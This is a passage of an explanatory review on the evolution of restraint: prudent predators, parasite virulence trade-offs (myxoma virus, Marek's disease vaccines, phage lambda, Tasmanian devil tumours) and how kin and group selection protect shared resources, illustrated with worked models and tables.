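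The greedy predator's basic reproduction number has fallen from 10 to 2, while the restrained predator's is still 5. If a disease raises the predators' death rate from 0.2 to 0.5, the restrained predator can survive but the greedy one dies out, because even with 200 of its remaining prey, its growth rate before deaths would be only 0.4. The disease triggers the extinction, but the greedy predator was vulnerable because it had destroyed its best food long before.

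In the full model, species arrive one at a time in a community that represents one patch among many. Each new predator inherits its general aggressiveness, with a small mutation, from a predator already in the model, but its attack rates on particular prey are random. The communities settled at about 260 prey species and 147 predator species. Average aggressiveness converged to the same level even when its starting values differed by a factor of 100. At that level, an arriving predator had an average basic reproduction number of about 17, or about 7 in a simplified version of the model.

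To spread, a predator has to colonise other patches before it dies out in its own. More aggressive predators establish themselves more easily, though the benefit levels off as aggressiveness rises. They also tend to die out sooner, because competitors are more likely to displace them. They overlap more with competitors than restrained predators do, and because they have destroyed their best prey, they have no more food to spare.

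This trade-off produces prudence only because the model also assumes that mutations usually make predators worse at hunting, with only about 20% raising the attack rate. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg acknowledge that without this bias, attack rates would rise until prey species dwindled and all the predators eventually died out. At the steady state, selection still favours slightly more aggressive predators, but harmful mutations cancel its effect. The bias is realistic, but it means the restraint in this model comes partly from the decay of hunting ability.

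### How well does the field evidence fit?

Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg compare their theory with three kinds of field data. If destroying the best prey limits basic reproduction numbers, these numbers should be similar and fairly low across established species. Fisheries scientists estimate a closely related quantity called steepness, which is the number of young fish that join a stock when it is at a fifth of its unfished size, divided by the number that join when it is unfished. Typical estimates cluster around 0.8.

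A steepness of 0.8 corresponds to a basic reproduction number of 16 with the curve that fisheries scientists usually fit, and to a little under 5 with the formula from the food-web theory. Both are low enough to fit the theory, but the clustering could have other explanations. One is that very high reproduction numbers cause dangerous population swings, although Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg reply that swings in fish stocks are too small for this explanation to hold. Fisheries scientists also often assume a typical steepness when data are scarce, so not every published value is independent evidence.

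The theory also predicts what should happen when an overly aggressive predator arrives from elsewhere. It should multiply, deplete its prey, level off and later decline, apparently for some unrelated reason. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg describe four invasions that fit at least part of this pattern:

| Invader | What happened | Evidence that it depleted its prey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comb jelly in the Black Sea | Outbreak in 1989, then a fivefold fall over three years; another sharp fall in 1999 after a predator of comb jellies arrived | It reduces the amount and variety of animal plankton |
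| Lionfish in the Bahamas and Gulf of Mexico | Grew by 71% a year on Bahamian reefs, levelled off, then fell by up to 99% at some sites | Field experiments in which it wiped out local prey |
| Signal crayfish in 44 Swedish lakes | 41% of populations collapsed, after 10.8 years on average | Fewer invertebrates in Finnish lakes with the crayfish |
| Argentine ants at 150 sites in New Zealand | 40% of populations disappeared, typically after 10 to 18 years | Their diet shifts away from animal prey the longer they occupy a site |

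The crayfish are the most persuasive case, because the researchers who followed them considered predatory eels and crayfish plague as causes and rejected both. The comb jelly's second decline has an obvious explanation, which is the predator that eats it. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg chose these cases as illustrations and say that only a systematic survey could show how common the pattern is. At most, the invasions show that aggressive newcomers tend to fail, not that native predators evolved restraint.

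The remaining comparison is between the food predators need and the food available to them. Small animals in the open sea live at food densities close to, or below, the minimum they need according to laboratory measurements. They may survive by finding denser patches of food. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg call this match "manifest prudence", but greedy predators would produce it too. In the calculation at the start of this section, every type of predator reduces its prey to exactly the number it needs, whether that is 100 or 25.

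A comparison between fresh and salt water is more informative. For their size, freshwater water fleas search water for food about a tenth as fast as marine copepods, small crustaceans that live in much the same way. Food is usually more plentiful in fresh water, so the theory predicts this difference. But the comparison covers only two groups of animals, and they differ in many other ways.

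## When do parasites evolve to spare their hosts?

Parasites evolve to do less harm when a strain loses more new infections by killing its host than it gains by spreading faster. Even then, the parasite can still kill most of its hosts. A strain loses fewer infections by harming its host when other strains share the host, when new hosts are plentiful, or when a vaccine keeps the host alive. Parasites seldom wipe out a host species on their own, because they usually run short of hosts to infect first. A contagious cancer in Tasmanian devils could be an exception, but the devils had not died out as of 2025.

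### Why harmlessness is not the usual endpoint

A parasite strain spreads if it infects more new hosts than its rivals do. Killing a host reduces that spread only by the infections the host would otherwise have passed on. If the parasite harms the host by multiplying, a harmless strain may multiply too little to spread. Many biologists once believed that parasites become harmless given enough time, since a parasite that kills its host destroys its own habitat. That belief makes the same mistake as the idea that predators hold back for the good of their species.

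A simple model weighs the two effects. Let α be the parasite's virulence, the extra death rate of infected hosts, and let c be the rate at which infections otherwise end, through recovery or death from other causes. An infection then lasts 1/(c + α) days on average. If the host infects others at a rate β(α) during that time, the total number of new infections it causes when all other hosts are susceptible is

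R0 = β(α)/(c + α).

Suppose that transmission rises with virulence but with diminishing returns, so that β = √α, and that c is 0.04 per day.

| Virulence per day | Average length of infection | New infections per day | R0 | Infected hosts killed by the parasite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 20 days | 0.1 | 2.0 | 20% |
| 0.04 | 12.5 days | 0.2 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 0.16 | 5 days | 0.4 | 2.0 | 80% |

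The middle strain wins if the population is well mixed and each host carries only one strain. A strain with an R0 of 2 stops increasing when half the hosts are still susceptible, because each case then only replaces itself. At that point, each case of the middle strain still causes 1.25 new ones. The middle strain spreads until only 40% of hosts are susceptible, when each case of a rival strain causes only 0.8 new ones, so the rivals die out. As with the predators in the last section, the winner is the type that can persist with the fewest victims available.

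Selection in this example therefore favours a parasite that kills half its hosts, because a strain that killed more or fewer would leave fewer descendants. The parasite does not sacrifice any of its own reproduction by sparing the other half.

The fraction of hosts that the best strain kills depends on how quickly the gains in transmission diminish as virulence increases. If transmission rises as α to the power k, with k between 0 and 1, the best strain kills a fraction k of its hosts. It kills half of them when k is 0.5 (a square root) and nine in ten when k is 0.9. If transmission rises in direct proportion to virulence, there is no intermediate optimum. With β = 5α, the three strains in the table have R0 values of 1, 2.5 and 4, and R0 keeps rising towards 5 as virulence increases.

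If the other rate, c, doubles to 0.08, the best virulence in the square-root example also doubles, because the parasite gains less by sparing a host that will soon die or recover anyway.

### Rabbits and myxoma virus

Myxoma virus causes a mostly harmless skin tumour in its natural host, a South American relative of the rabbit called the tapeti, but in European rabbits it causes the deadly disease myxomatosis. Australia released the virus in 1950 to control its wild rabbits. Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2022), in *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, put the original strain's death rate at 99.8% and say it killed tens if not hundreds of millions of rabbits within a few months.

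Mosquitoes and fleas carry myxoma virus on their mouthparts after probing infected skin. The original strain killed a rabbit in about 10 to 12 days, which left insects little time to pick up the virus. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that within two years, strains that killed 90–99% of infected rabbits had become dominant, even though people kept releasing the deadlier virus. Most of the viruses that researchers collected between 1951 and 1980 killed 60–95% of laboratory rabbits, which survived for 17 to 28 days on average. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* explains that much milder strains did not take over because the rabbits' immune systems could control them.

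The early history fits the trade-off model well, although the virus killed most of the rabbits it infected. In experiments with ordinary laboratory rabbits, viruses that killed 50–70% spread best, but the most common viruses in the field were somewhat deadlier. Kerr and colleagues suggest that this was because wild rabbits were becoming resistant. A virus that spreads best in susceptible rabbits may be too weak to spread as well in resistant ones.

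*Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023) reconstructs the rise of resistance from trials in which researchers infected wild rabbits with known strains. By 1961 the original strain killed only 71% of rabbits from one district in Victoria. Resistance rose quickly for ten years, levelled off for another 10 to 15, and rose again after Australia introduced rabbit fleas as another carrier. The plateau may have had less to do with the virus than with food shortages, which made surviving the disease less of an advantage. Rabbits had become numerous again, and at one site in the late 1960s a fifth of the sub-adults caught myxomatosis, recovered, and soon died, apparently of hunger.

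The virus did not keep getting milder. *Next step in the ongoing arms race (2017)* reports that most Australian isolates from the 1990s caused an immune collapse resembling septic shock in laboratory rabbits, and that some killed faster than the original strain. Isolates from 2012 to 2015 varied widely. In one trial of five viruses, three killed every rabbit by day 13, while five of the six rabbits given another were still alive when the trial ended on day 19.

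These results do not show that the virus has become deadlier to wild rabbits. Kerr and colleagues suspect that it evolved to suppress inflammation in the skin, which would let it persist where insects feed. In a laboratory rabbit with no resistance, the same suppression may let bacteria overrun the body. Antibacterial drugs extended the average survival of rabbits infected with one 1990s virus from 11.7 to 16.1 days but made no difference for those infected with the original strain, so the old and new viruses kill in different ways. Cooke and colleagues note that nobody had estimated wild rabbits' resistance for almost 30 years, which makes it hard to say how it now compares with the virus's virulence.

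### Vaccines that let the virus through

The trade-off model predicts that some "leaky" vaccines, which keep a host alive without stopping it from infecting others, favour more virulent parasites. *The Need for Evolutionarily Rational Disease Interventions* explains that faster-growing strains gain an advantage because they lose less transmission to host death when hosts are vaccinated.

Suppose every host gets a vaccine that cuts the death rate from α to 0.1α but leaves transmission unchanged. In the square-root example, the best value of α for the parasite then rises from 0.04 to 0.4. The parasite would kill half the vaccinated hosts, the same share as before the vaccine, but 91% of any unvaccinated hosts. A vaccine that blocked transmission completely would not have this effect.

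*Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens* (Read, Baigent and colleagues, 2015) tested part of this argument on Marek's disease, a viral cancer of chickens. The researchers infected vaccinated and unvaccinated birds with five strains. The mildest killed 60% of unvaccinated birds over two months, and the two deadliest killed all of them within ten days, before the birds had shed much virus. Vaccinated birds shed less virus each day but lived much longer. With the deadliest strain, vaccination raised the total amount of virus shed by several orders of magnitude, to more than the mildest strain produced.

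They then housed groups of ten infected birds with ten healthy, unvaccinated companions:

| Strain | Companions infected by unvaccinated birds | Companions infected by vaccinated birds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 595, slightly less deadly | All | All, typically nine days sooner |
| Md5 | None | All |
| 675A | None | All |

The companions that caught Md5 or 675A died. Without vaccination, these two strains killed too quickly to spread. Strain 595 took only six days longer to kill every bird in an unvaccinated group, but those birds shed about 100 times as much virus in total, enough to infect all their companions. The deadliest strain also spread among modern commercial broilers whose mothers had been vaccinated. All the companions caught it whether or not they had been vaccinated themselves, and the vaccinated ones stayed infectious for about two weeks longer.

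The experiments show that vaccination can keep extremely virulent strains in circulation, but not that it created them. *The industrialization of farming may be driving virulence evolution* points out that the disease became much worse in the early 1960s, when farmers began to crowd chickens into large flocks, years before the first vaccines in 1970. Read and colleagues mention that the lifespan of broilers has halved, which in the trade-off model raises c and so favours higher virulence even without a vaccine.

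Leaky vaccines can also protect unvaccinated birds. *Livestock disease resilience* describes experiments in which unvaccinated birds were less likely to fall ill if the birds that infected them had been vaccinated, probably because they received a smaller dose of the pathogen. A vaccine may therefore make infections milder in the short term while favouring more dangerous strains in the long term.

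### When strains share a host

So far, each host has carried only one strain, which bears the whole loss if it kills the host. If two unrelated strains infect the same host, the host becomes a commons, because each strain keeps the gain from its own transmission while both lose if the host dies early.

In the square-root example, suppose that every infected host carries two strains and that their virulences add up. If both have a virulence of 0.04, each causes 1.67 new infections per host. If one strain's virulence rises to 0.08, it causes 1.77 and its rival causes only 1.25. The rival would then cause the most new infections at a virulence of 0.12, and the escalation has no stopping point. Once both strains exceed about 0.21, each causes fewer than one new infection per host, even if all other hosts are susceptible, and the parasite begins to die out.

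In most real populations, shared infections would become rarer as the parasite declined. Strains would again have hosts to themselves, and selection would favour lower virulence. The escalation would then slow, as it does among trees when they run out of neighbours to compete with.

Different parasite species can also share a host. Alharbi, Sandhu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting implementation of multiple natural enemies in pest management*, modelled the use of several parasite species at once to control a pest. Each added species caused the others to evolve higher virulence, and in some cases one or more parasites evolved to extinction. Adding more parasite species did not always reduce the number of pests.

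Sharing a host does not always favour faster exploitation. When viruses that infect bacteria share a cell, they also share public goods, such as coat proteins. Domingo-Calap and colleagues describe an experiment with the phage f1 in which many viruses entered each cell. Mutants that had lost more than 70% of their genome soon accumulated, because they could copy themselves quickly and use proteins made by complete viruses. This kind of competition harms the virus population but need not make it more harmful to the host.

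Evolution inside a single host can be short-sighted even if the infection began with one strain. Mutants that multiply faster, or invade new tissue, can outgrow the rest within days. If they cannot get from that tissue to another host, they die out when the host recovers or dies, but by then they have harmed the host. The same selection then starts again in the next host. Ordinary cancers are an extreme case, since the cell lineages that spread most successfully through a body die with it.

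### Why new epidemics favour killers

Virulence also tends to be higher early in an epidemic. When nearly every host is susceptible, a strain gains more from infecting others quickly than from keeping its present host alive. In the square-root example, the number of infections with a given strain grows at the rate

s√α − (0.04 + α),

where s is the fraction of hosts that are susceptible. At the start, when s is close to 1, a strain with a virulence of 0.25 grows at 0.21 a day and the eventual winner, at 0.04, grows at only 0.12. After a month at those rates, the deadlier strain has gained on the other by a factor of about 15. It keeps growing faster until fewer than 70% of hosts are susceptible, and then the milder strain starts to catch up.

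Berngruber, Froissart and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Virulence in Emerging Epidemics*, saw this reversal in phage lambda, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. After entering a cell, lambda either kills it and releases new viruses or inserts itself into the cell's DNA. An inserted virus passes to the daughter cells when the bacterium divides, and it protects the cell from further infection by lambda. The mutant λcI857 kills its host much more often than ordinary lambda does.

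The researchers put the mutant and the normal virus, in equal numbers, into stirred vessels with a steady supply of fresh medium. In vessels where 1% of the bacteria were infected at the start, the mutant's share grew for about seven hours, then began to fall as the last healthy cells disappeared. In vessels where every cell was already infected, its share fell from the beginning.

Benhamou, Blanquart and colleagues later fitted a more detailed model to the same data in *Evolution of virulence in emerging epidemics* (2024). Once almost every cell carried the virus, the speed of the mutant's decline depended simply on how much more often it left its host's DNA and killed the cell. Killing a cell harmed the virus in this experiment mainly by preventing daughter cells from inheriting it. Many parasites do not pass from parent to offspring, but the same reversal should occur whenever a shorter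 infection reduces their later transmission.

For a disease that has just reached a new population, its early virulence may therefore be a poor guide to where it will settle.

### Does local spread make parasites prudent?

In the last section's grid model, local spread restrained predators because greedy strains mostly starved their own descendants. For the same reason, local spread might lead parasites to spare their hosts.

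Lion and Boots (2010), in *Are parasites “prudent” in space?*, found that whether parasites evolve to spare their hosts depends on what happens to hosts after infection. In their simplest model, hosts recover, become susceptible again and never die. Local spread slows evolution in this model but doesn't change how heavily the parasite ends up exploiting its hosts, because crowding among related parasites reduces the benefits of faster transmission and longer infection in the same proportion.

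In another version, infected hosts die and leave gaps that healthy neighbours' offspring can fill. Faster transmission then has an additional disadvantage, and purely local spread favours a more prudent parasite. The effect disappears if hosts breed so quickly that few gaps remain. Lasting immunity can also favour prudence, because a fast-spreading parasite surrounds itself with immune hosts. Most human diseases kill too few people to change population size much, so Lion and Boots expect local spread to restrain mainly diseases that leave long-lived immunity.

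Even for a deadly disease, parasites can evolve to be more virulent when infection is partly local and partly long-distance than when hosts mix completely. In one model, virulence peaks at an intermediate level of long-distance spread. Distant infections make neighbouring parasites less closely related, and they give a strain new hosts after it has used up those nearby. So a measure that reduced long-distance contacts without stopping them could, in principle, favour a more virulent parasite.

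Berngruber, Lion and Gandon (2015), in *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies*, used phage lambda again to test the effect of mixing. Earlier experiments on local spread, including one with phage T4, had used viruses that always kill their host cells. Normal lambda killed about 40% of newly infected cells, while the mutant killed 96%. The researchers placed equal numbers of cells carrying each type on a layer of healthy bacteria and moved the viruses to a fresh layer each day for three days.

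On undisturbed layers, the mutant's competitive success fell about 100-fold after the first day. Mixing the cells in liquid for 24 hours raised it about fivefold, and shorter or drier mixing gave results in between. On an undisturbed layer, normal lambda filled its surroundings with living cells that were immune to further infection. These cells kept the mutant from reaching healthy ones, but mixing carried it past them.

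Adding a fresh layer each day may have helped the mutant in the mixed cultures by keeping those cultures in the early phase of an epidemic. In the accompanying model, the more prudent virus gains the advantage at every level of mixing once healthy hosts become scarce.

Results from other phages are less consistent. Domingo-Calap and colleagues report that the phage ID11, grown with spatial structure, evolved to attach to bacteria less efficiently. This gave the bacteria more time to multiply before infection, so the virus eventually infected more of them. But in a phage of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, greedy strains won wherever bacteria were scarce, regardless of spatial structure.

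### Can a parasite exterminate its host?

A parasite usually disappears before its host does. If contacts fall in proportion to host numbers, a parasite with an R0 of 2.5 at normal host density cannot keep spreading once density drops below 40% of normal. A very virulent strain can fail to spread even in a dense population, as Md5 and 675A did among unvaccinated chickens.

This protection fails when transmission is frequency-dependent, the exception described in the section on theory, because infected animals still meet as many others after the population shrinks.

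A reservoir host, another species that keeps the parasite circulating, also removes the protection. If most infections occur in a common species that tolerates the parasite, killing every member of a rare species barely reduces the parasite's spread, so selection does not favour mildness in the rare species. The rare host's extinction would not be evolutionary suicide for the parasite or the host. Australia had no reservoir of the original myxoma virus, which is one reason the virus could adapt to European rabbits so quickly. A parasite that survives outside its hosts can also kill them with little effect on its spread. Marek's disease virus, for instance, can remain infectious in poultry dust for months.

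Even a parasite that would die out in a larger host population can threaten a small one. An epidemic that kills 95% of 100,000 animals leaves 5,000 to rebuild the population. The same death rate in a population of 40 leaves two, which may be the same sex and so unable to breed.

### The Tasmanian devil's contagious cancer

Devil facial tumour disease is a good test of these ideas because it is nearly always fatal and its host lives wild on a single island. The parasite is the cancer cells, which pass between devils through bites, often during mating or feeding. Unlike most cancers, it can therefore outlive its first host. Researchers first recorded the disease in 1996, although *In vitro competition between two transmissible cancers* says it probably arose in the 1980s. *Complex associations between cancer progression and immune gene expression* reports that devil numbers have fallen by 68%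 overall and by 82% in some places.

Biting during mating may keep the tumour spreading at low density, because even scattered devils seek mates. That would be close to frequency-dependent transmission, in which a parasite can keep spreading until its host is extinct.

If the devils did die out, their extinction would not be evolutionary suicide, because their own adaptation would not have caused it. The tumour would die with them, but it was already deadly when researchers discovered it. To call the tumour's extinction evolutionary suicide, researchers would have to show that it could have persisted with the devils until selection among tumour lineages favoured a more destructive form.

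Tasmanian devils now look less likely to go extinct than they once did. *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils* cites several models, based on long-term monitoring, as evidence against extinction. It also warns that nobody knows how well devils can persist at very low numbers, and that traffic and habitat loss add to the danger. In *The devil in more detail* (September 2025), Storfer, Beer and colleagues reported that devils were persisting although the tumour had spread through most of their range, but they still considered range-wide extinction possible. A second contagious cancer, discovered in 2014, remained confined to the southeast of the island, according to *No Evidence for Distinct Transcriptomic Subgroups of Devil Facial Tumor Disease (DFTD)* (2025).

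Researchers disagree about whether the original tumour has settled into a stable relationship with its host. A 2020 study by Patton and colleagues used tumour genomes to estimate that each case now leads to about one new case, which would mean the disease is no longer expanding. Stammnitz, Gori and Murchison (2024) reply in *No evidence that a transmissible cancer has shifted from emergence to endemism* that the study misidentified mutations and used flawed methods. Their criticism removes the support for that estimate but does not show that the disease is still expanding.

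Some of the clearest changes so far are in the devils. They breed younger than before, and researchers have seen some tumours shrink and disappear. It is less certain whether these changes reflect genetic adaptation. Some studies found changes in genes linked to cancer and immunity within four to six generations of the disease's arrival, while another found no significant difference across the genome.

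## How do kinship and group structure protect a shared resource?

Kinship protects a shared resource because selfish individuals harm relatives that carry the same genes. A lineage that has a resource to itself bears the whole loss from ruining it, whereas one of a hundred equal lineages sharing it bears about a hundredth. Dividing a population into groups can also protect the resource, because groups with more cooperators leave more offspring. Experiments with viruses and bacteria support both ideas. But the protection weakens when relatives compete with each other for space, when unrelated migrants or new mutants enter a group, and when groups last for too many generations.

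### How relatedness limits selfishness

In Frank's formula from the first section, an individual with competitiveness x, in a group that averages y, has success

w = (x/y)(1 − y).

Competitiveness rose there until the group's output, 1 − y, fell to zero, because the group was so large that one mutant hardly changed the group's average. The outcome changes if a mutant's neighbours tend to carry the same mutation.

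Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely interacting individuals are to share a heritable trait than individuals drawn at random. In this model, each individual counts as a member of its own group, so a group of four equally large, unrelated lineages has a relatedness of one quarter.

Suppose that everyone in the population has competitiveness y, and that a mutation lowers its carriers' competitiveness by a small amount d. A carrier loses part of its share of the group's output, which costs it d(1 − y)/y. But the group's average also falls, by rd, because relatives carry the mutation too. The carrier gains rd/y from this, since its neighbours compete less and the group produces more. The mutation spreads if the gain exceeds the cost, which simplifies to

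r > 1 − y.

Restraint spreads when the group's output is below relatedness, r, and greed spreads when it is above. Evolution stops when output equals r and competitiveness equals 1 − r.

This is an instance of Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. A helpful trait spreads if rb > c, where r is the relatedness between the helper and the recipients, b is the benefit to the recipients, and c is the cost to the helper.

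| Equal, unrelated lineages in each group | Relatedness | Stable competitiveness | Group output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1% |

In the third row, a typical individual has a success of 0.25. If one of the four lineages in a group raises its competitiveness to 0.85, its members' success falls to 0.247 and their neighbours' to 0.218. That lineage does better than its neighbours but worse than lineages in other groups, which stay at 0.25. Competitiveness therefore settles at 0.75 only if lineages compete with the whole population. Likewise, the herders in the first section stopped adding animals only if their offspring scattered over many pastures.

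Frank points out that relatedness, r, in kin selection describes any association between group members' behaviour or genes, whether or not common descent produced it. Bacteria often live among relatives because daughter cells stay close to where they formed.

Frank also modelled what happens when a group's survival depends on its members' restraint. His colonies grow for a fixed number of generations before they send out migrants, and larger colonies are more likely to survive. Restraint in a young colony makes it larger in every later generation of growth, so selection favours more of it. The stable level of cooperation becomes

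r(1 + γ)/(1 + rγ),

where γ measures how much cooperation now improves the colony's chances of surviving later.

Suppose four equal lineages share a colony, and its chance of surviving each generation of growth is proportional to the square root of its size. With eight generations of growth ahead, γ is 4 and the stable level of cooperation is 62.5%. That level falls to 50% with four generations ahead, and to 25% in a mature colony. This effect can make weakly related groups quite cooperative, but it cannot replace relatedness. With a hundred lineages, a γ of 4 raises cooperation from 1% to only about 5%.

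### How cooperators can lose in every group and still spread

Group selection arises when groups with different compositions survive or reproduce at different rates. An example with invented numbers shows how it can favour cooperators even though cheaters do better within every group.

Suppose two groups have 100 members each, and cooperators make up 80% of one and 20% of the other. If a share p of a group cooperates, each cheater leaves 1 + 5p offspring. Each cooperator leaves 0.5 fewer because it puts resources into the good that the whole group uses.

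| | Cooperators | Cheaters | Cooperators' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First group | 80 → 360 | 20 → 100 | 80% → 78% |
| Second group | 20 → 30 | 80 → 160 | 20% → 16% |
| Both together | 100 → 390 | 100 → 260 | 50% → 60% |

Cooperators become a smaller share of both groups but a larger share of the total population, because the group that has more of them grows much faster. *Selection on many levels* (Khan, 2007) uses a similar pair of groups to explain the argument of *Unto Others*, a book by the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson.

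If the two groups stay separate and keep growing by the same rule, the cooperators' gain is temporary. Their overall share peaks at 71% after four generations. By then 98% of all individuals belong to the first group, so the difference in growth between groups can barely raise that share any further. Cheaters keep gaining inside the first group, and cooperators are in the minority by the twelfth generation.

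Cooperators can keep gaining only if new groups form and differ in composition. If everyone mixed and then split at random into groups of 100, the groups would be too similar for cooperators to keep gaining, because each would have about 60% cooperators and none would grow much faster than the rest. Groups with few founders differ more by chance. In this example, if everyone mixes after each generation and random founders start the new groups, cooperators gain whenever each group has fewer than ten founders.

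Hamilton's rule explains why the limit is ten. In the original two groups, the average cooperator lives in a group with 68% cooperators and the average cheater in one with 32%, and the difference, 0.36, is the relatedness. Because offspring numbers rise by 5p, the average cooperator gains 5 × 0.36 = 1.8 more offspring from its group than the average cheater does, well above the 0.5 it loses by cooperating. With n random founders, relatedness is 1/n, and 5/n is greater than 0.5 only if n is below ten.

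### Viruses in small wells

In 2006 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested whether group structure could prevent a tragedy of the commons among viruses. They grew T4, a phage that infects the bacterium *E. coli*, with its host in plates of 96 small wells. Phages that kill all the bacteria in a well have nothing left to infect, so they die out there unless migrants arrive.

A robot moved small amounts of culture between wells, so that survivors from one could restock another. Too little migration would have left wells empty, and too much would have made all the populations crash together.

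The experiment compared migration only from nearby wells with migration allowed from anywhere in the network.

When migration was unrestricted, the phages evolved to enter and burst their hosts quickly. These phages, which Kerr and colleagues called "rapacious", displaced slower, "prudent" phages when both types shared a supply of bacteria. But they were less productive than prudent phages when each type had bacteria to itself, because they wiped out the bacteria too soon. When migration was local, prudent phages dominated, though they were less infectious and less virulent.

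A hypothetical example shows why the source of migrants matters. Suppose a prudent phage leaves 100 descendants in a well of its own and a rapacious one leaves 40. In a shared well, the rapacious phage leaves 45 and the prudent one only 5. If the two types are equally common, prudent phages leave more descendants overall as long as they share fewer than 60% of their wells with the other type. Unrestricted migration lets a rapacious phage reach any well in the network, whereas under local migration most arrivals come from wells where their close relatives live, so fewer wells are shared.

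In 2010 Kerr's laboratory traced the difference between the two types largely to a single gene, *rI*. When more phages attack a cell that T4 has already infected, a working copy of this gene delays bursting, which leaves time to make more phages. Mutants without a working copy burst the cell early. They won in competition but were less productive, and they were more common under unrestricted migration.

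The experiment is strong evidence because the treatments differed only in their pattern of migration, and because the rapacious phages arose on their own rather than being added by the experimenters. It is weaker evidence that local migration can create restraint. T4 becomes rapacious when it loses a working gene, so local migration may have mostly preserved restraint that the ancestral phage already had.

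The result does agree with most of the models of local spread in parasites that *The adaptive evolution of virulence* reviews.

### Setting relatedness in the laboratory

Kerr and colleagues altered relatedness indirectly, through migration. Experimenters can also set it directly by choosing how many cells start each new population. If one cell starts a population, all its members are clones, and cheaters have no cooperators to exploit. If many cells from a mixed culture start the population, cheaters and cooperators grow together.

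West and Griffin describe such an experiment on *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* infecting mice. The normal strain used quorum sensing, the signalling system that switches on many of the bacterium's shared products, and the cheater did not. The normal strain outcompeted the cheater at high relatedness but lost to it at low relatedness. They call this pattern very repeatable across experiments that start with a mixture of the two types.

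Viruses inside a single cell follow a similar rule. Domingo-Calap and colleagues describe experiments on Φ6, a phage of *Pseudomonas*, in which the number of phages per bacterium determined how often two variants shared a cell. One variant, a cheater, reproduced best in cells it shared with the other, a cooperator, but cells containing only cheaters produced fewer phages than cells containing only cooperators. Later experiments confirmed that cheaters cannot take over if cooperators mostly share cells with one another.

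Relatedness is harder to measure in nature because nobody can watch which wild bacteria help which, so biologists have estimated it from DNA. If some of the benefit of a cooperative gene goes to unrelated cells, selection on that gene is weaker than on a gene whose benefits stay in the cell, and more mutations should persist in the cooperative gene. West and Griffin report that *P. aeruginosa* and *Bacillus subtilis* both show this pattern, and that it implies an average relatedness of about 0.8.

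Cooperative genes might also vary more because cells use them less often, but when researchers compared shared and private traits that are both controlled by quorum sensing, the shared ones still varied more. In Frank's basic model, a relatedness of 0.8 would mean an output of 80% of the maximum, so natural bacteria may lose relatively little to cheating. But West and Griffin think that relatedness is fairly low in the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, where *P. aeruginosa* loses its shared iron scavengers.

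Comparisons between species also support a role for kinship. Bacteria that form groups by staying together after they divide, such as filamentous cyanobacteria, are more likely to have sterile helper cells than bacteria whose groups form when separate cells come together. Kin selection predicts this difference because a cell that never divides can pass on its genes only by helping relatives reproduce. However, the two kinds of species may also differ in other ways.

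### When relatives compete with each other

An individual that stays close to home lives among relatives, but those relatives may compete for the same food and space. This competition can cancel the benefit of helping them.

In the two-group example, cooperators gained because the first group could grow to 460 while the second grew to 190. Suppose instead that each site has room for only 100, so offspring compete for places at the site where they were born. The first group still produces more offspring, but it ends up no larger than the second. Cooperators then fall from 50% of the population to 47%, even though relatedness and the number of births are unchanged.

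Rankin and colleagues similarly state that restraint evolves most easily when individuals interact with close relatives but compete with the whole population.

In 2004, Ashleigh Griffin and colleagues varied relatedness and the scale of competition in experiments with *P. aeruginosa*. The bacteria evolved to make more of their shared iron-scavenging molecules when relatedness was high. They made fewer when competition was local, and relatedness then had less effect.

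Local competition does not always cancel the whole benefit, because a productive group may be able to expand into empty land nearby or send out more migrants than other groups. How much staying close to relatives protects the resource therefore depends on where the extra offspring can go.

### Migrants and mutants

Migration lowers relatedness by bringing unrelated individuals into a group. If unrelated migrants make up 10% of a group that otherwise consists of one clone, relatedness is about 0.81. If they make up half, it is about 0.25, which in Frank's basic model would reduce output to a quarter.

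Some migration is still necessary for productive groups to found new groups or replace those that collapse. The T4 experiment suggests that restraint can survive migration if most migrants come from nearby and so are more likely to be relatives.

Even a group that begins as a single clone and receives no migrants can produce its own cheaters. If a bacterium grows into a colony of 100 million cells, and one cell division in a million creates a cheater, about a hundred such mutations will occur along the way. Frank notes that mutants like these can spread quickly within a group, even if they damage it and contribute little to the population in the long run. The problem is worst in large microbial colonies, which go through many generations before they disperse. In *Evolution of cooperation and conflict in experimental bacterial populations*, Rainey and Rainey found cheaters that arose this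 way in their floating mats.

Starting each new group from a single cell removes most of these mutants. If cheaters had no growth advantage, they would make up only about 13 in a million cells in the final colony of 100 million. A randomly chosen founder would almost always be a cooperator, and its colony would start with a relatedness of 1. In a later experiment with the same species of bacteria, groups that competed to reproduce, each through a single cooperative cell, evolved high levels of cooperation. The advantage of starting from one cell may also be one reason most animals begin life as a fertilised egg.

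### Groups that last too long

Selection between groups is weak if groups rarely die or reproduce. Suppose cheaters leave 1% more offspring than cooperators in the same group and begin as one in a thousand members. If the group lasts 100 generations, they make up less than 0.3% of it at the end. If it lasts 1,000 generations, they make up about 95%. Cheaters will therefore usually take over a long-lived group before a more cooperative group replaces it.

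Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their own numbers for the good of their population. A serious problem for his theory is that a bird population can last for hundreds of generations, and less restrained birds have another chance to leave more young each breeding season. Bacteria that disperse and form new groups every few generations are much better candidates for group selection. Other long-lived societies may need other protection, such as policing, to remain productive.

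### Are kin and group selection the same process?

Many biologists regard kin selection and group selection as two ways of describing one process. In the two-group example, both show that cooperators become more common. In terms of kinship, cooperators gain 1.8 offspring from being with other cooperators and lose 0.5 by contributing to the shared good. In terms of groups, the first group's faster growth raises the cooperators' share by 12.5 percentage points, and the cheaters' advantage inside each group lowers it by 2.5, for a net rise of 10.

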